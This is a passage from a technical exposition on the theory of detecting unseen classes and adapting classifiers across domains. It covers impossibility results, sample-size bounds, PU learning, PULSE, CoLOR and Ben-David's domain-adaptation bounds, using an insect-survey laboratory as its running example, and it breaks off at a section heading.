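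A richer hypothesis space does not solve the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the learner use any accept/reject rule and prove that for every learner there is a pair of distributions with disjoint supports on which its expected risk is at least π(1 − π), however many examples it draws. At π = 10%, this lower bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

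### Conditions that make detection learnable

The 1,000-value example became solvable because the sample could eventually cover all the known values. Fang and colleagues prove that, when known and unseen classes have disjoint supports, some fully connected network architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The same is true for detection with softmax or energy scores computed from these networks. If the number of inputs is finite, larger networks of the same kind also work.

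Digital photographs technically meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits. If the unseen class can be any image outside the support of the known classes, the learner must be trained on nearly all the images that known insects produce before it can safely reject the rest, so the theorem guarantees very little for an insect laboratory.

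Other positive results restrict the pairs of known and unseen distributions instead of the inputs. If only finitely many known distributions are possible and the feature space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each known distribution, H must contain one classifier that is nearly optimal both on the known classes and against every unseen distribution that might accompany it. The excess risk then shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n.

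Garov and Chaudhuri give a counterexample to an earlier conjecture that a condition of this kind is enough whenever H is learnable in the supervised sense. The condition they quote is weaker than the 2024 paper's compatibility condition, because it allows a different classifier for each pair. In their counterexample, many unseen distributions accompany the same known one, and no single classifier in H works against them all. Compatibility therefore fails there, so the example does not show that compatibility is insufficient.

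Another result of Fang and colleagues assumes that an equal mixture of known and unseen inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout a fixed region of finite volume. This prevents an unseen class from having all its probability in a tiny gap, so any sizeable area without known specimens must belong to it. Detection is then learnable if H contains a perfect classifier for each pair and is not too complex.

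Detection is also learnable if unseen classes stay more than a fixed distance from the known ones in a closed and bounded feature space. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the lowest possible risk, provided that the known classes are learnable. They leave the detection of near classes, which may overlap with the known ones, as an open question, and conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. A developer who claims that a detector finds unseen classes therefore needs to specify which ones, because no amount of known-class data can support the claim for all of them.

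### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

The definition of learnability so far, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability, requires one ε(n) for all pairs. For a chosen excess risk ε and failure probability δ, some number N(ε, δ) of examples is enough for every pair in the domain space. In non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still stop and return a classifier within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown distributions, with no limit that holds for all pairs.

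To show what is learnable in each sense, Garov and Chaudhuri use a cautious rule. Given a sample S, the rule considers every pair whose known distribution could have produced S and accepts only the inputs that lie outside the unseen support in all those pairs:

$$B(S) = \bigcap_{\substack{\text{pairs with}\\ S\,\subseteq\,\text{known support}}} \big(\text{unseen support}\big)^{c}$$

The superscript c means "everything outside". If the true pair belongs to the domain space, this rule never accepts an unseen-class input, and its only errors are false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the assumptions. If the laboratory assumes only disjoint supports, an unseen species could occupy any value not yet in the sample, so the rule accepts only exact repeats of the training examples. If the laboratory also knows that unseen species always differ from known ones by more than 0.5 mm, a known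 specimen of 7 mm makes the range from 6.5 to 7.5 mm safe to accept, and further specimens gradually cover the rest of the known range.

The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs with n numerical features. A "size limit" is an upper bound, known in advance, on the diameter of the known support.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
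| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | With a size limit |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for the known or the unseen inputs | Yes | With a size limit |
| Disjoint supports and a convex known support (n ≥ 2) | No | No |
| The same, with a density for the known inputs (n ≥ 2) | Yes | No, even with a size limit |

"Smooth" here means Hölder continuous, so the density f changes by at most C‖x − y‖^γ between points x and y, for constants C and γ given to the learner in advance. If the unseen density is smooth, it is zero at every known specimen and can rise only slowly nearby, so accepting a small enough region around each specimen admits few unseen insects. If the known density is smooth, known insects are rare near any unseen class, so the detector can be limited to accepting regions that contain many known specimens. Smoothness removes the need for a fixed distance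 between the classes, but their supports must still be disjoint. This rules out a Gaussian density, which is smooth but positive over the entire feature space, so no unseen class can be disjoint from it.

A convex support contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the detector can safely accept everything inside the smallest convex shape around its sample. It can still reject almost every new specimen of the known classes if nearly all of them lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because the shape around a finite sample is then a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners. This cannot happen if the distribution has a density, because the edge then has zero probability. Convexity is hard to believe for an insect classifier, though, because if the known classes are mayflies and midges, it means that no new species can have features between the two.

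### The number of examples

For a fixed distance τ and a known support of diameter at most R, the proof by Garov and Chaudhuri gives an explicit sample size. Cut the feature space around the known support into M cubes whose diagonals have length τ. With n features, M is at most (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ. One specimen in a cube makes the whole cube safe to accept. Cubes that each hold less than ε/M of the known probability contribute less than ε in total, so the detector can afford to miss them. N specimens all miss any one of the other cubes with probability at most e^(−εN/M). There are at most M such cubes, so the chance of missing at least one is at most Me^(−εN/M), and setting this equal to δ gives

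$$N = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

With two features, R = 10τ and ε = δ = 5%, M is 800 and N is about 155,000. With ten features and the same ratio, N is about 9 × 10²⁰, and modern image classifiers use hundreds of features. A simple proof shows that these values of N are sufficient, but a much smaller N would be enough if the known insects filled only a small part of the feature space. Still, a laboratory cannot assume that a few thousand photographs are enough just because detection is learnable.

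Without a size limit, the laboratory doesn't know R and cannot calculate N before collecting data, but it can run a pilot study. By an argument in the same paper, a ball centred on the first specimen and just large enough to contain the next (2/ε) ln(2/δ) specimens holds at least 1 − ε/2 of the known probability, with confidence 1 − δ/2. For ε = δ = 5% the pilot needs about 148 specimens, and the ball's radius then determines how many more the laboratory must collect. For convex supports the radius is not enough, because the number of specimens needed also depends on how much probability lies close to the support's edge.

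The laboratory therefore can't use a non-uniform guarantee to work out how many specimens it needs, or how good its detector is if it already has 10,000 specimens and cannot collect more. It can still measure the false-alarm rate on fresh specimens of known species, as for any detector, but it cannot measure the distance τ. If a new species differs from a known one by only 0.3 mm when the laboratory assumed 0.5 mm, the detector may accept it every time, and the laboratory could not discover this from the training data.

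### Artificial examples of unseen classes

Another approach replaces the missing examples with artificial ones. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, scatter points across the feature space, for example uniformly, and estimate the density of known inputs at each point. Points where this density is close to zero serve as training examples for the "unseen" class. The resulting bound on the gap between the measured and the true risk has two parts:

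$$\text{gap} \le \text{estimation error} + \pi\,(d + \Lambda)$$

More known-class examples and more artificial points can make the estimation error small. The discrepancy d measures how differently the classifier can behave on real and artificial unseen inputs, and Λ is the lowest total error that any classifier in H achieves on both kinds. Adding known-class data does not reduce d. Suppose H includes the rule that rejects everything, and a detector misses 2% of the artificial points but 60% of the inputs from a real new species. Then d is at least 0.58, and at π = 10% the bound allows a gap of at least 5.8 percentage points.

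These two terms disappear under the further assumption that H contains a detector that perfectly separates known from unseen inputs across the whole feature space, and that H also contains every combination of this detector with one of its classifiers for the known classes. The excess risk then falls at a rate close to 1/√n. This result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the definition in the 2021 paper lets the required sample size depend on the unknown distributions.

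In a test with two crescent-shaped known classes, accuracy came close to 100% with 15,000 training examples, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n. The unseen test points were uniformly distributed, so the artificial examples matched them well and the test provided little information about d. With handwritten digits as known classes, the method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, averaged over classes) of 0.953 on random noise but 0.825 on letters from other alphabets. Giving the artificial points more weight lowered the score on noise but, up to a point, raised it on letters, so a developer with only known-class data could not tell which weight to use.

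### Whether benchmark data meet the assumptions

Detectors do much better on benchmarks than one might expect from the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that benchmark data have favourable properties, such as a clear distance between known and unseen classes. They did not measure any distances, and they acknowledge that their theorems do not fully explain why detectors work in practice.

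The CLIP-based detector's better results on far test sets than on near ones partly support the idea, but the familiarity hypothesis predicts the same pattern without assuming disjoint supports. A gap between two benchmark datasets would not show that the supports are disjoint, because any two finite sets of images are some distance apart unless they share an image. The relevant comparison is whether new known-class images lie closer to the training data than unseen-class images do. The nearest-neighbour score measures this, and its imperfect results in the study by Krumpl and colleagues suggest that no single radius around the training examples would have separated the two groups. The supports may still be disjoint, because there may be too few training images to fill the known region.

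Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that nobody chooses benchmark classes to defeat a particular detector, and they expect an average-case theory to give more positive results. But averaging alone is not enough, because in the 1,000-value example the unseen species was placed at random and 100 known specimens still gave no way to find it. An average-case guarantee would need evidence from outside the known classes that most new species fall outside the gaps in the known data.

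## Detecting new classes with unlabeled deployment data

A laboratory that has used its classifier for a season already has unlabelled photographs of unseen species, which provide evidence that the training data cannot. Suppose 3% of training specimens have striped legs, compared with 12% of deployment specimens. If the known species look the same as before and keep their relative frequencies, they account for at most 3 of those 12 percentage points, so unseen species must account for at least 9.

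The same reasoning gives a way to rank specimens. Let p_kn, p_un and p_mix be the densities of known-class inputs, unseen-class inputs and all deployment inputs. Deployment data are a mixture, p_mix = (1 − π)p_kn + πp_un, and dividing by p_kn gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{kn}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{un}}(x)}{p_{\text{kn}}(x)}$$

The two ratios rise and fall together, so a model that learns to tell deployment photographs from training photographs also learns to rank specimens by how likely they are to be new, even if π is unknown. The learner could not choose between rankings using known-class data alone. It still needs a threshold for calling a specimen new, and a guarantee on the detection rate depends on where that threshold is set.

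### A threshold that limits missed detections

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, start from any fixed anomaly score, which is higher for stranger inputs (the reverse of the scores described earlier). Let F_kn(t), F_un(t) and F_mix(t) be the shares of known-class, unseen-class and deployment inputs that score at most t. The laboratory can estimate F_kn from a clean sample of known species and F_mix from unlabelled deployment specimens. It cannot observe F_un, but the mixture equation gives it:

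$$F_{\text{mix}}(t) = (1-\pi)F_{\text{kn}}(t) + \pi F_{\text{un}}(t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F_{\text{un}}(t) = \frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t) - (1-\pi)F_{\text{kn}}(t)}{\pi}$$

If the system raises an alarm for scores above t, F_un(t) is the share of unseen-class specimens it misses. The algorithm picks the largest t at which the estimate of F_un(t) is at most q, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

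Suppose that π is 10% and that 90% of known specimens and 81.5% of deployment specimens score at most 0.6. Then F_un(0.6) = (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 5%, so a threshold of 0.6 misses 5% of the unseen-class specimens and raises a false alarm on 10% of the known ones. But if the deployment figure is really 82%, the threshold misses 10% of the unseen-class specimens, because dividing by π multiplies any sampling error in F_mix by ten.

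### How much data the guarantee needs

The proof uses an inequality that Massart published in 1990. For n independent examples, it limits the largest gap between a measured curve F̂ and the true curve F:

$$P\Big(\sup_t |\hat F(t)-F(t)| > \lambda\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\lambda^2}$$

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality, but this bound covers all thresholds at once, which matters because the algorithm chooses its threshold after seeing the data. If the measured F_kn and F_mix are both within λ of the truth, the estimate of F_un is off by at most λ(2 − π)/π. Setting that equal to ε, and giving each sample a failure probability of 1 − √(1 − δ), leads to the theorem. If each sample contains

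$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

examples, the detection rate is at least 1 − q − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

With π = 10% and ε = δ = 5%, n is about 315,000. The laboratory needs that many clean specimens and as many again from deployment, which makes each sample seven times the size of AquaMonitor. At q = 5%, samples of this size guarantee a detection rate of only 90%. Guaranteeing 95%, with q and ε both 2.5%, requires about 1.26 million specimens per sample. If π is 1% and the other settings stay at 5%, each sample needs about 35 million. For a fixed total, an even split between the two samples is close to optimal when π is small, and the unlabelled sample's share should grow with π.

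If an expert can identify new species, far fewer specimens are needed. Raising an alarm at or above the lowest anomaly score among 29 randomly drawn unseen-class specimens gives a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 29 miss the lowest-scoring tenth of their class is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. At π = 10%, the expert would have to identify roughly 290 deployment specimens to find those 29, whereas the unlabelled method needs 630,000 specimens. The threshold may be lower than necessary, which adds false alarms. The unlabelled method makes most sense where nobody can supply such labels.

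### An upper bound on π, and what stays uncontrolled

The laboratory rarely knows π, but the theorem also holds with an upper bound π′ in its place. Using π′ amounts to treating some known specimens as unseen:

$$F'_{\text{un}}(t) = \frac{(\pi'-\pi)F_{\text{kn}}(t) + \pi F_{\text{un}}(t)}{\pi'}$$

Liu and colleagues assume that, for any threshold, the share of known specimens that score below it is at least as large as the share of deployment specimens that do. Under this assumption, F′_un is never smaller than F_un, so a threshold that keeps F′_un below q also keeps the true share of missed specimens below q.

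But a loose bound can make the detector useless. If π is 10% and the laboratory assumes 20%, half of its supposed unseen class consists of known specimens. Keeping F′_un at or below 5% then requires F_kn to be at most 10%, so at least 90% of known specimens set off an alarm, however good the score is. In experiments, overestimating π by 0.2 to 1 percentage point raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 points and the false-alarm rate by as much as 24.6 points.

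Even with the correct π, the theorem does not limit false alarms, just as conformal p-values do not limit missed detections. If the score separates the classes poorly, the system may have to flag nearly everything to meet the detection target. The laboratory can measure the false-alarm rate on its clean sample, but it can't get both a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate from such a score.

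The theorem also assumes that future unseen-class inputs come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample, although their share of the data may change. If the sample contained a new mosquito species and a new mayfly species arrives next year, the guarantee does not cover the mayfly. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate for insect surveys but not for adversaries, who can choose inputs that the detector misses.

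In the benchmark tests, q was 5%, and detection rates came very close to 95% on the four largest of eight datasets, with only about 5,300 to 10,000 examples per sample. The theorem's sample size is therefore pessimistic, though 10,000 examples may not be enough on other datasets. False-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85% on six UCI datasets. They were generally high on images, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where the score was the maximum softmax probability and 800 classes were unseen.

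### Estimating π and learning from positive and unlabelled data

Data alone cannot determine π, because a new species could look exactly like a known one in photographs. Estimators therefore rely on the assumption that some kind of input comes only from known classes. Suppose 20% of clean specimens have a wing pattern that no unseen species shares, and 18% of deployment specimens have it. Known classes then make up 18/20, or 90%, of deployment, so π is 10%. Unseen specimens with that pattern would raise the ratio, so estimators use the kind of input for which it is smallest.

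If unseen species occur in every region, even the smallest ratio is too high and the estimate of π is too low. Underestimating π is the more dangerous error. With a score that separates the classes well, a laboratory that assumes 5% when π is 10% can set a threshold that misses 52% of unseen-class specimens. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators in simulations and combined five of them with their threshold rule on the UCI datasets. Most became more accurate with more data. They recommend computing three estimates, then using their own bootstrap method if the three agree and a classifier-based method called C-ROC if they don't, but C-ROC tended to underestimate π in the simulations. They know of no method that gives a useful upper bound on π in this setting, so the PAC guarantee still depends on outside knowledge.

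Machine-learning researchers call this setting positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. The labelled examples all belong to one "positive" class, here the known species taken together, and the unlabelled ones are a mixture of positives and negatives. The aim is to estimate the mixture and to train a classifier that separates the two. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, describe several ways to train it. One uses the same subtraction as the threshold rule. If ℓ_new(x) is the loss for failing to call x new, then

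$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{un}}[\ell_{\text{new}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[\ell_{\text{new}}] - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{kn}}[\ell_{\text{new}}]$$

Both terms on the right can be measured, so no labelled negatives are needed. But a large network can memorize which photographs came from which sample. It then classifies every deployment photograph as new and every training photograph as known, and the estimated loss on the right becomes negative, which is impossible for a true loss. One remedy, non-negative PU learning, replaces negative values with zero. Another, CVIR, discards the share 1 − π of deployment inputs that look most like known classes before each pass through the data, and trains on the rest as examples of the new class. Memorizing known specimens as new then no longer lowers the training loss.

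### When class frequencies change as well

All these methods subtract the known classes in their training proportions. If a warm spring doubles the number of midges, the methods subtract too few of them, and the surplus looks like a new species. At π = 10%, an error of one percentage point in F_kn shifts the estimate of F_un by nine percentage points.

Garg and colleagues study open-set label shift, which combines label shift among the known classes with the arrival of one new class. Several new species together count as one new class. They aim to estimate the frequency of every class, including the new one, and to train a classifier for deployment.

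Even unlimited data may not be enough for this. Garg and colleagues prove that there must be a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known-class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that they differ enough to work out the known classes' frequencies. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, which has five possible inputs and two known classes, A and B, the last two columns give two distributions of the new class that both fit the data.

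| Input | Class A (%) | Class B (%) | Deployment (%) | New class if π = 40% (%) | New class if π = 31% (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 56 | 35.6 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20.7 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 30.5 | 76.25 | 98.4 |

In the first solution, A and B each make up 30% of the deployment data. In the second, A makes up 19% and B 50%. The new class is absent from inputs 3 and 4 in one solution and from inputs 1 and 2 in the other, and the data don't favour either solution.

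Either of two stronger conditions guarantees a unique answer. Strong positivity requires each known class to produce some inputs that no other class, known or new, produces. Separability requires that the new class share no inputs with any known class and that the known-class distributions be linearly independent. A laboratory can use its labelled data to check whether mayflies have a wing pattern that the other known classes lack, but it has to assume that the new species lacks the pattern too.

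Strong positivity suggests treating each of the k known classes as the positive class in its own PU problem and assigning whatever share is left to the new class. The errors then add up. PU methods tend to overestimate the positive share, and if 50 known species are each 0.2 percentage points too high, the estimate for the new class is 10 points too low. PULSE, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, avoids this in four steps:

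1. Train a classifier on the known classes. For each class, find a probability cutoff above which nearly all inputs belong to it. Divide the share of deployment inputs above the cutoff by the share of that class's labelled examples above it, which estimates the class's frequency in deployment.
2. Rescale these frequencies to sum to one, so that errors common to all classes largely cancel, and resample the labelled data to match them.
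3. Treat the resampled data as the positive class in a single PU problem. Estimate π and train a detector with CVIR, alternating between the two.
4. Let the detector decide how probable it is that an input is new, and divide the remaining probability among the known classes with the first classifier, adjusted for the new frequencies.

Garg and colleagues prove that the frequency estimates converge if the cutoffs in step 1 isolate pure groups. If they don't, the method can fail. Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets with simulated shift, two of which are shown in the table. DANCE is an earlier method that adapts to deployment data without a precise assumption about the shift. The domain discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell training data from deployment data.

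| Method | CIFAR-10: overall accuracy (%) | Detection rate (%) | Error in π (points) | CIFAR-100: overall accuracy (%) | Detection rate (%) | Error in π (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DANCE | 70.4 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 47.3 | 1.2 | 28.0 |
| Domain discriminator | 47.4 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 4.6 |
| k separate PU problems | 83.6 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 36.3 | 99.1 | 29.8 |
| PULSE | 86.1 | 88.4 | 0.8 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 7.8 |

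PULSE had the highest overall accuracy on all seven datasets and the most accurate estimate of π on six; the domain discriminator's estimate was better on CIFAR-100. Solving k separate problems detects nearly every new input, but only because it labels so many inputs as new that accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100 drops to 22.6%. The comparison has two weaknesses. The earlier methods ran with default settings, and the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the deployment data in the main tests, far more than most laboratories would expect.

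### When the known classes change in other ways

Label shift doesn't cover a new lamp, or a season when most mayflies are young larvae. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, allow the distribution of known-class inputs to change in any way that meets two conditions. First, some classifier in the hypothesis space perfectly separates the new class from the known ones. Second, every known-class input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in training. They call such changes background shift. Brighter photographs satisfy the second condition if a few training photographs were equally bright. If the new lamp produces colours that the old one never did, known species in those colours are indistinguishable from a new class.

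Strong positivity is enough under label shift, but not under background shift. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem that satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier, yet on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. For example, suppose the training mayflies have dark or pale wings, and pale-winged specimens become much more common in deployment. The extra specimens could be mayflies in new proportions, or a new species that looks just like the pale ones. Label shift fixes the proportion of mayflies that are pale, so the extra specimens must be a new species, but under background shift both explanations are possible, and only the assumption of separability rules out the look-alike species.

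With unlimited data and both conditions satisfied, a domain discriminator would work, because only the new class produces inputs that never occur in training. With limited data, a flexible network can separate the two samples by whatever differs most, which may be the lamp. The method of Chaudhari and colleagues, CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), doesn't ask the detector to separate them completely. For N_S training inputs in S and N_T deployment inputs in T, its basic rule is

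$$\min_h \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}[h \text{ flags } x] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}[h \text{ flags } x] \ge a$$

The detector must flag at least a share a of the deployment inputs while flagging as few training inputs as possible. If a equals π, flagging exactly the new class achieves this with no false alarms. A later formula in the paper, which adds the known-class labels, reverses the inequality in this constraint, so a detector that flags nothing would satisfy it as printed.

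Since π is unknown, CoLOR trains one network with several detection outputs, each for a different value of a. It then selects the output that flags the most held-out deployment inputs while flagging fewer than 1% of held-out training inputs. The network also learns to classify the known classes, so both tasks use the same features. The 1% limit applies to training data, so false alarms on known species may be more frequent in deployment.

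Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian data, the constrained rule can reach an AUROC above 90% where a domain discriminator does worse than chance. The theorem's conditions can all hold only if known-class inputs outnumber new ones in the deployment sample by more than 65,000 to one. The theorem illustrates how a discriminator can fail, but it gives no detection rate for the networks in the experiments.

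Those experiments created background shift in three datasets. In SUN397 (photographs of scenes) and CIFAR-100, the mix of subtypes within each known class changed. In Amazon Reviews, the balance of positive and negative reviews changed, and the new class was an unfamiliar product category. The table adds AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against detection rate. AUPRC depends on π, and random guessing scores about π. ARPL is a detector trained on known classes only.

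| Method | SUN397: AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) | CIFAR-100: AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) | Amazon Reviews: AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARPL | 71 | 12 | 76 | 18 | 70 | 27 |
| Domain discriminator | 91 | 54 | 70 | 24 | 72 | 43 |
| PU learning (subtracted loss) | 76 | 21 | 67 | 18 | 76 | 51 |
| PULSE | 73 | 15 | 72 | 17 | 63 | 21 |
| CoLOR | 98 | 91 | 77 | 33 | 79 | 54 |

CoLOR's lead is large only on SUN397. On CIFAR-100 it had the best AUROC in 10 of 25 runs, and PULSE and ARPL did slightly better on a measure that combines detection with accuracy on the known classes. The new class made up about 7% of deployment inputs on SUN397. For the other two datasets the paper gives averages of 7% and 16%, but its tables are inconsistent about which dataset has which average. CIFAR-100 probably has the 7% average, because one detector tested there ranked inputs better than chance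 but had an AUPRC of only 9%.

On SUN397, the shift reduced the domain discriminator's AUPRC from 100% to 54% and CoLOR's from 99% to 91%. PULSE reached only 20% even without the shift, so a violation of its label-shift assumption cannot be the main cause of its poor result. The new class was much rarer here than in the tests by Garg and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference in PULSE's results. In further tests on SUN397 by Chaudhari and colleagues, the other methods became much worse at detecting the new class as it became rarer, whereas CoLOR remained fairly robust.

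SUN397 also suits CoLOR's assumptions unusually well, because the known classes were indoor scenes and the new ones were outdoor scenes. A new mayfly species that differs from a known one only in a wing vein may violate the separability assumption in practice, and unlabelled photographs are not enough to tell whether it does.

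## Error bounds under domain shift and classifiers that may refuse

A change of conditions can raise a classifier's error on known species even when no new ones appear. Suppose the laboratory takes on a second river with the same species but different water, season and lamp. It has labelled photographs from the first river (the source) but only unlabelled ones from the second (the target), and it wants an upper bound on the error in the second. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Most of the theory covers two classes, so in this example the classifier separates mayflies from midges.

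### A bound on the target error

The standard bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to every classifier h in a hypothesis space H. Let R_S(h) and R_T(h) be the error rates of h on the source and the target, and let R_S(h, h′) and R_T(h, h′) be the shares of source and target inputs on which h and h′ disagree. The divergence measures how much the disagreement between two members of H can change from one domain to the other:

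$$\mathrm{div}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|R_S(h,h') - R_T(h,h')\big|$$

The quantity λ is the smallest combined error that any single hypothesis achieves on both domains, and h* is the hypothesis that achieves it:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in H}\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big] = R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. If h is wrong about a target photograph, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree on the target at most ½ div(S, T) more often than on the source. They disagree on a source photograph only if one of them is wrong about it, so R_S(h, h*) is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Together:

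$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h) &\le R_T(h^*) + R_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{div}(S,T)\\
&\le R_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{div}(S,T) + \lambda
\end{aligned}$$

The laboratory can measure the source error on held-out photographs from the first river. It can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs. This classifier must be a rule of the form "h and h′ disagree on x". If the best such rule misclassifies 40% of the photographs from each domain, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, which adds 20 percentage points to the bound. Finding the best rule is computationally intractable for most reasonable hypothesis spaces. Developers therefore train an approximate rule, which underestimates the divergence if it separates the domains less well than the best one.

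The estimate also needs a lot of data. For a hypothesis space of VC dimension V and m unlabelled examples from each domain, the theorem adds a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

For linear classifiers with 20 features, the VC dimension V is 21, and reducing this margin to five points at 95% confidence takes about 4.3 million examples from each domain. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 labelled examples from the target domain are enough to measure the target error to within five points with the same confidence, whatever has changed between the domains.

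Even with unlimited data, the bound can be very loose, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of hypotheses in H. In the earlier lamp example, bright photographs rose from 5% to 60% of the total and the error rose from 2.9% to 12.8%. If two hypotheses in H disagree on exactly the bright photographs, half the divergence is 0.55, so the bound on the target error is at least 57.9%.

### What λ hides

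Estimating the remaining term, λ, requires target labels. Suppose that photographs from the two rivers have the same distribution, but the second river's database swaps the two codes, which reverses the correct output for every photograph. The divergence is 0. A hypothesis with source error e has target error 1 − e, so λ is 1 for any choice of H. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source is wrong about every target photograph, and the bound, 0 + 0 + 1, equals its target error.

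Ben-David and colleagues assume only that some hypothesis does well on both domains, so the labelling rule may differ between them. A taxonomist who can identify specimens from both rivers by the same visible features has good evidence that a single rule exists. But λ is small only if H contains a rule close to the taxonomist's, and a linear classifier on 20 measurements may not come close. Other bounds have the same difficulty. About two-thirds of the entries for adaptation bounds in the overview in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

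A few target labels help in training as well as in testing. The learner can minimize a weighted error, with weight w on the labelled target examples and 1 − w on the source examples. This error differs from the target error by at most (1 − w)(½ div(S, T) + λ). If half the divergence is 20 points, λ is 5 points and w is 0.8, the two errors differ by at most five points. In tests on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting all examples equally.

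### Which assumptions are enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that every algorithm needs both a small divergence and a small λ, even if it uses the unlabelled target data during training and covariate shift holds, meaning that each input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee success? |
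|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, by the bound above |

The two negative theorems have the same form. For every ε > 0, there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which every learner can fail, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it receives. For each learner, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift and keeps the divergence (or λ) below ε, but gives the learner a target error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%. The result for small divergence holds for any H of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. The result for small λ needs only a mild condition on H, which threshold rules and linear classifiers meet.

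The construction for small divergence interleaves the two domains. Suppose the only feature is body length, which ranges from 5 to 10 mm and is measured in thousandths of a millimetre. Source specimens have the 2,500 odd values and target specimens the 2,500 even ones. H contains the rules "mayfly if shorter than t", and two such rules disagree on an interval of lengths. Odd and even values alternate, so any interval contains nearly the same share of the source values as of the target values, and half the divergence is only 0.04%. All source specimens are midges. The target specimens may be all midges or all mayflies, and covariate shift holds either way because no length occurs in both domains. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it returns, the target errors in the two cases sum to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

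Covariate shift alone allows the obviously unrealistic rule that an insect's species depends on the last digit of its length. Requiring λ to be small excludes this rule, because λ is 0 if the target specimens are midges and 1 if they are mayflies. Covariate shift is often paired with the requirement that every possible target input can also occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this requirement changes little, since the source can give the even values a probability so small that they never appear in the sample.

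A simpler example than the paper's shows the problem for small λ. In it, every source specimen is a mayfly shorter than 7 mm, and every target specimen is longer than 9 mm. If the target specimens are mayflies, a threshold of 12 mm classifies both domains correctly, and if they are midges, a threshold of 8 mm does. So λ is 0 in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which threshold to use. The paper also proves that reweighting source examples to resemble the target can raise the error as dramatically as it can lower it.

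Stronger assumptions can restore a guarantee. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume covariate shift, a strong relationship between the two distributions, and a small class of rules that contains a perfect one for the target. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled target ones, and the number of labelled source examples needed is no more than for ordinary learning with the same class of rules.

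### Why matching feature distributions can fail

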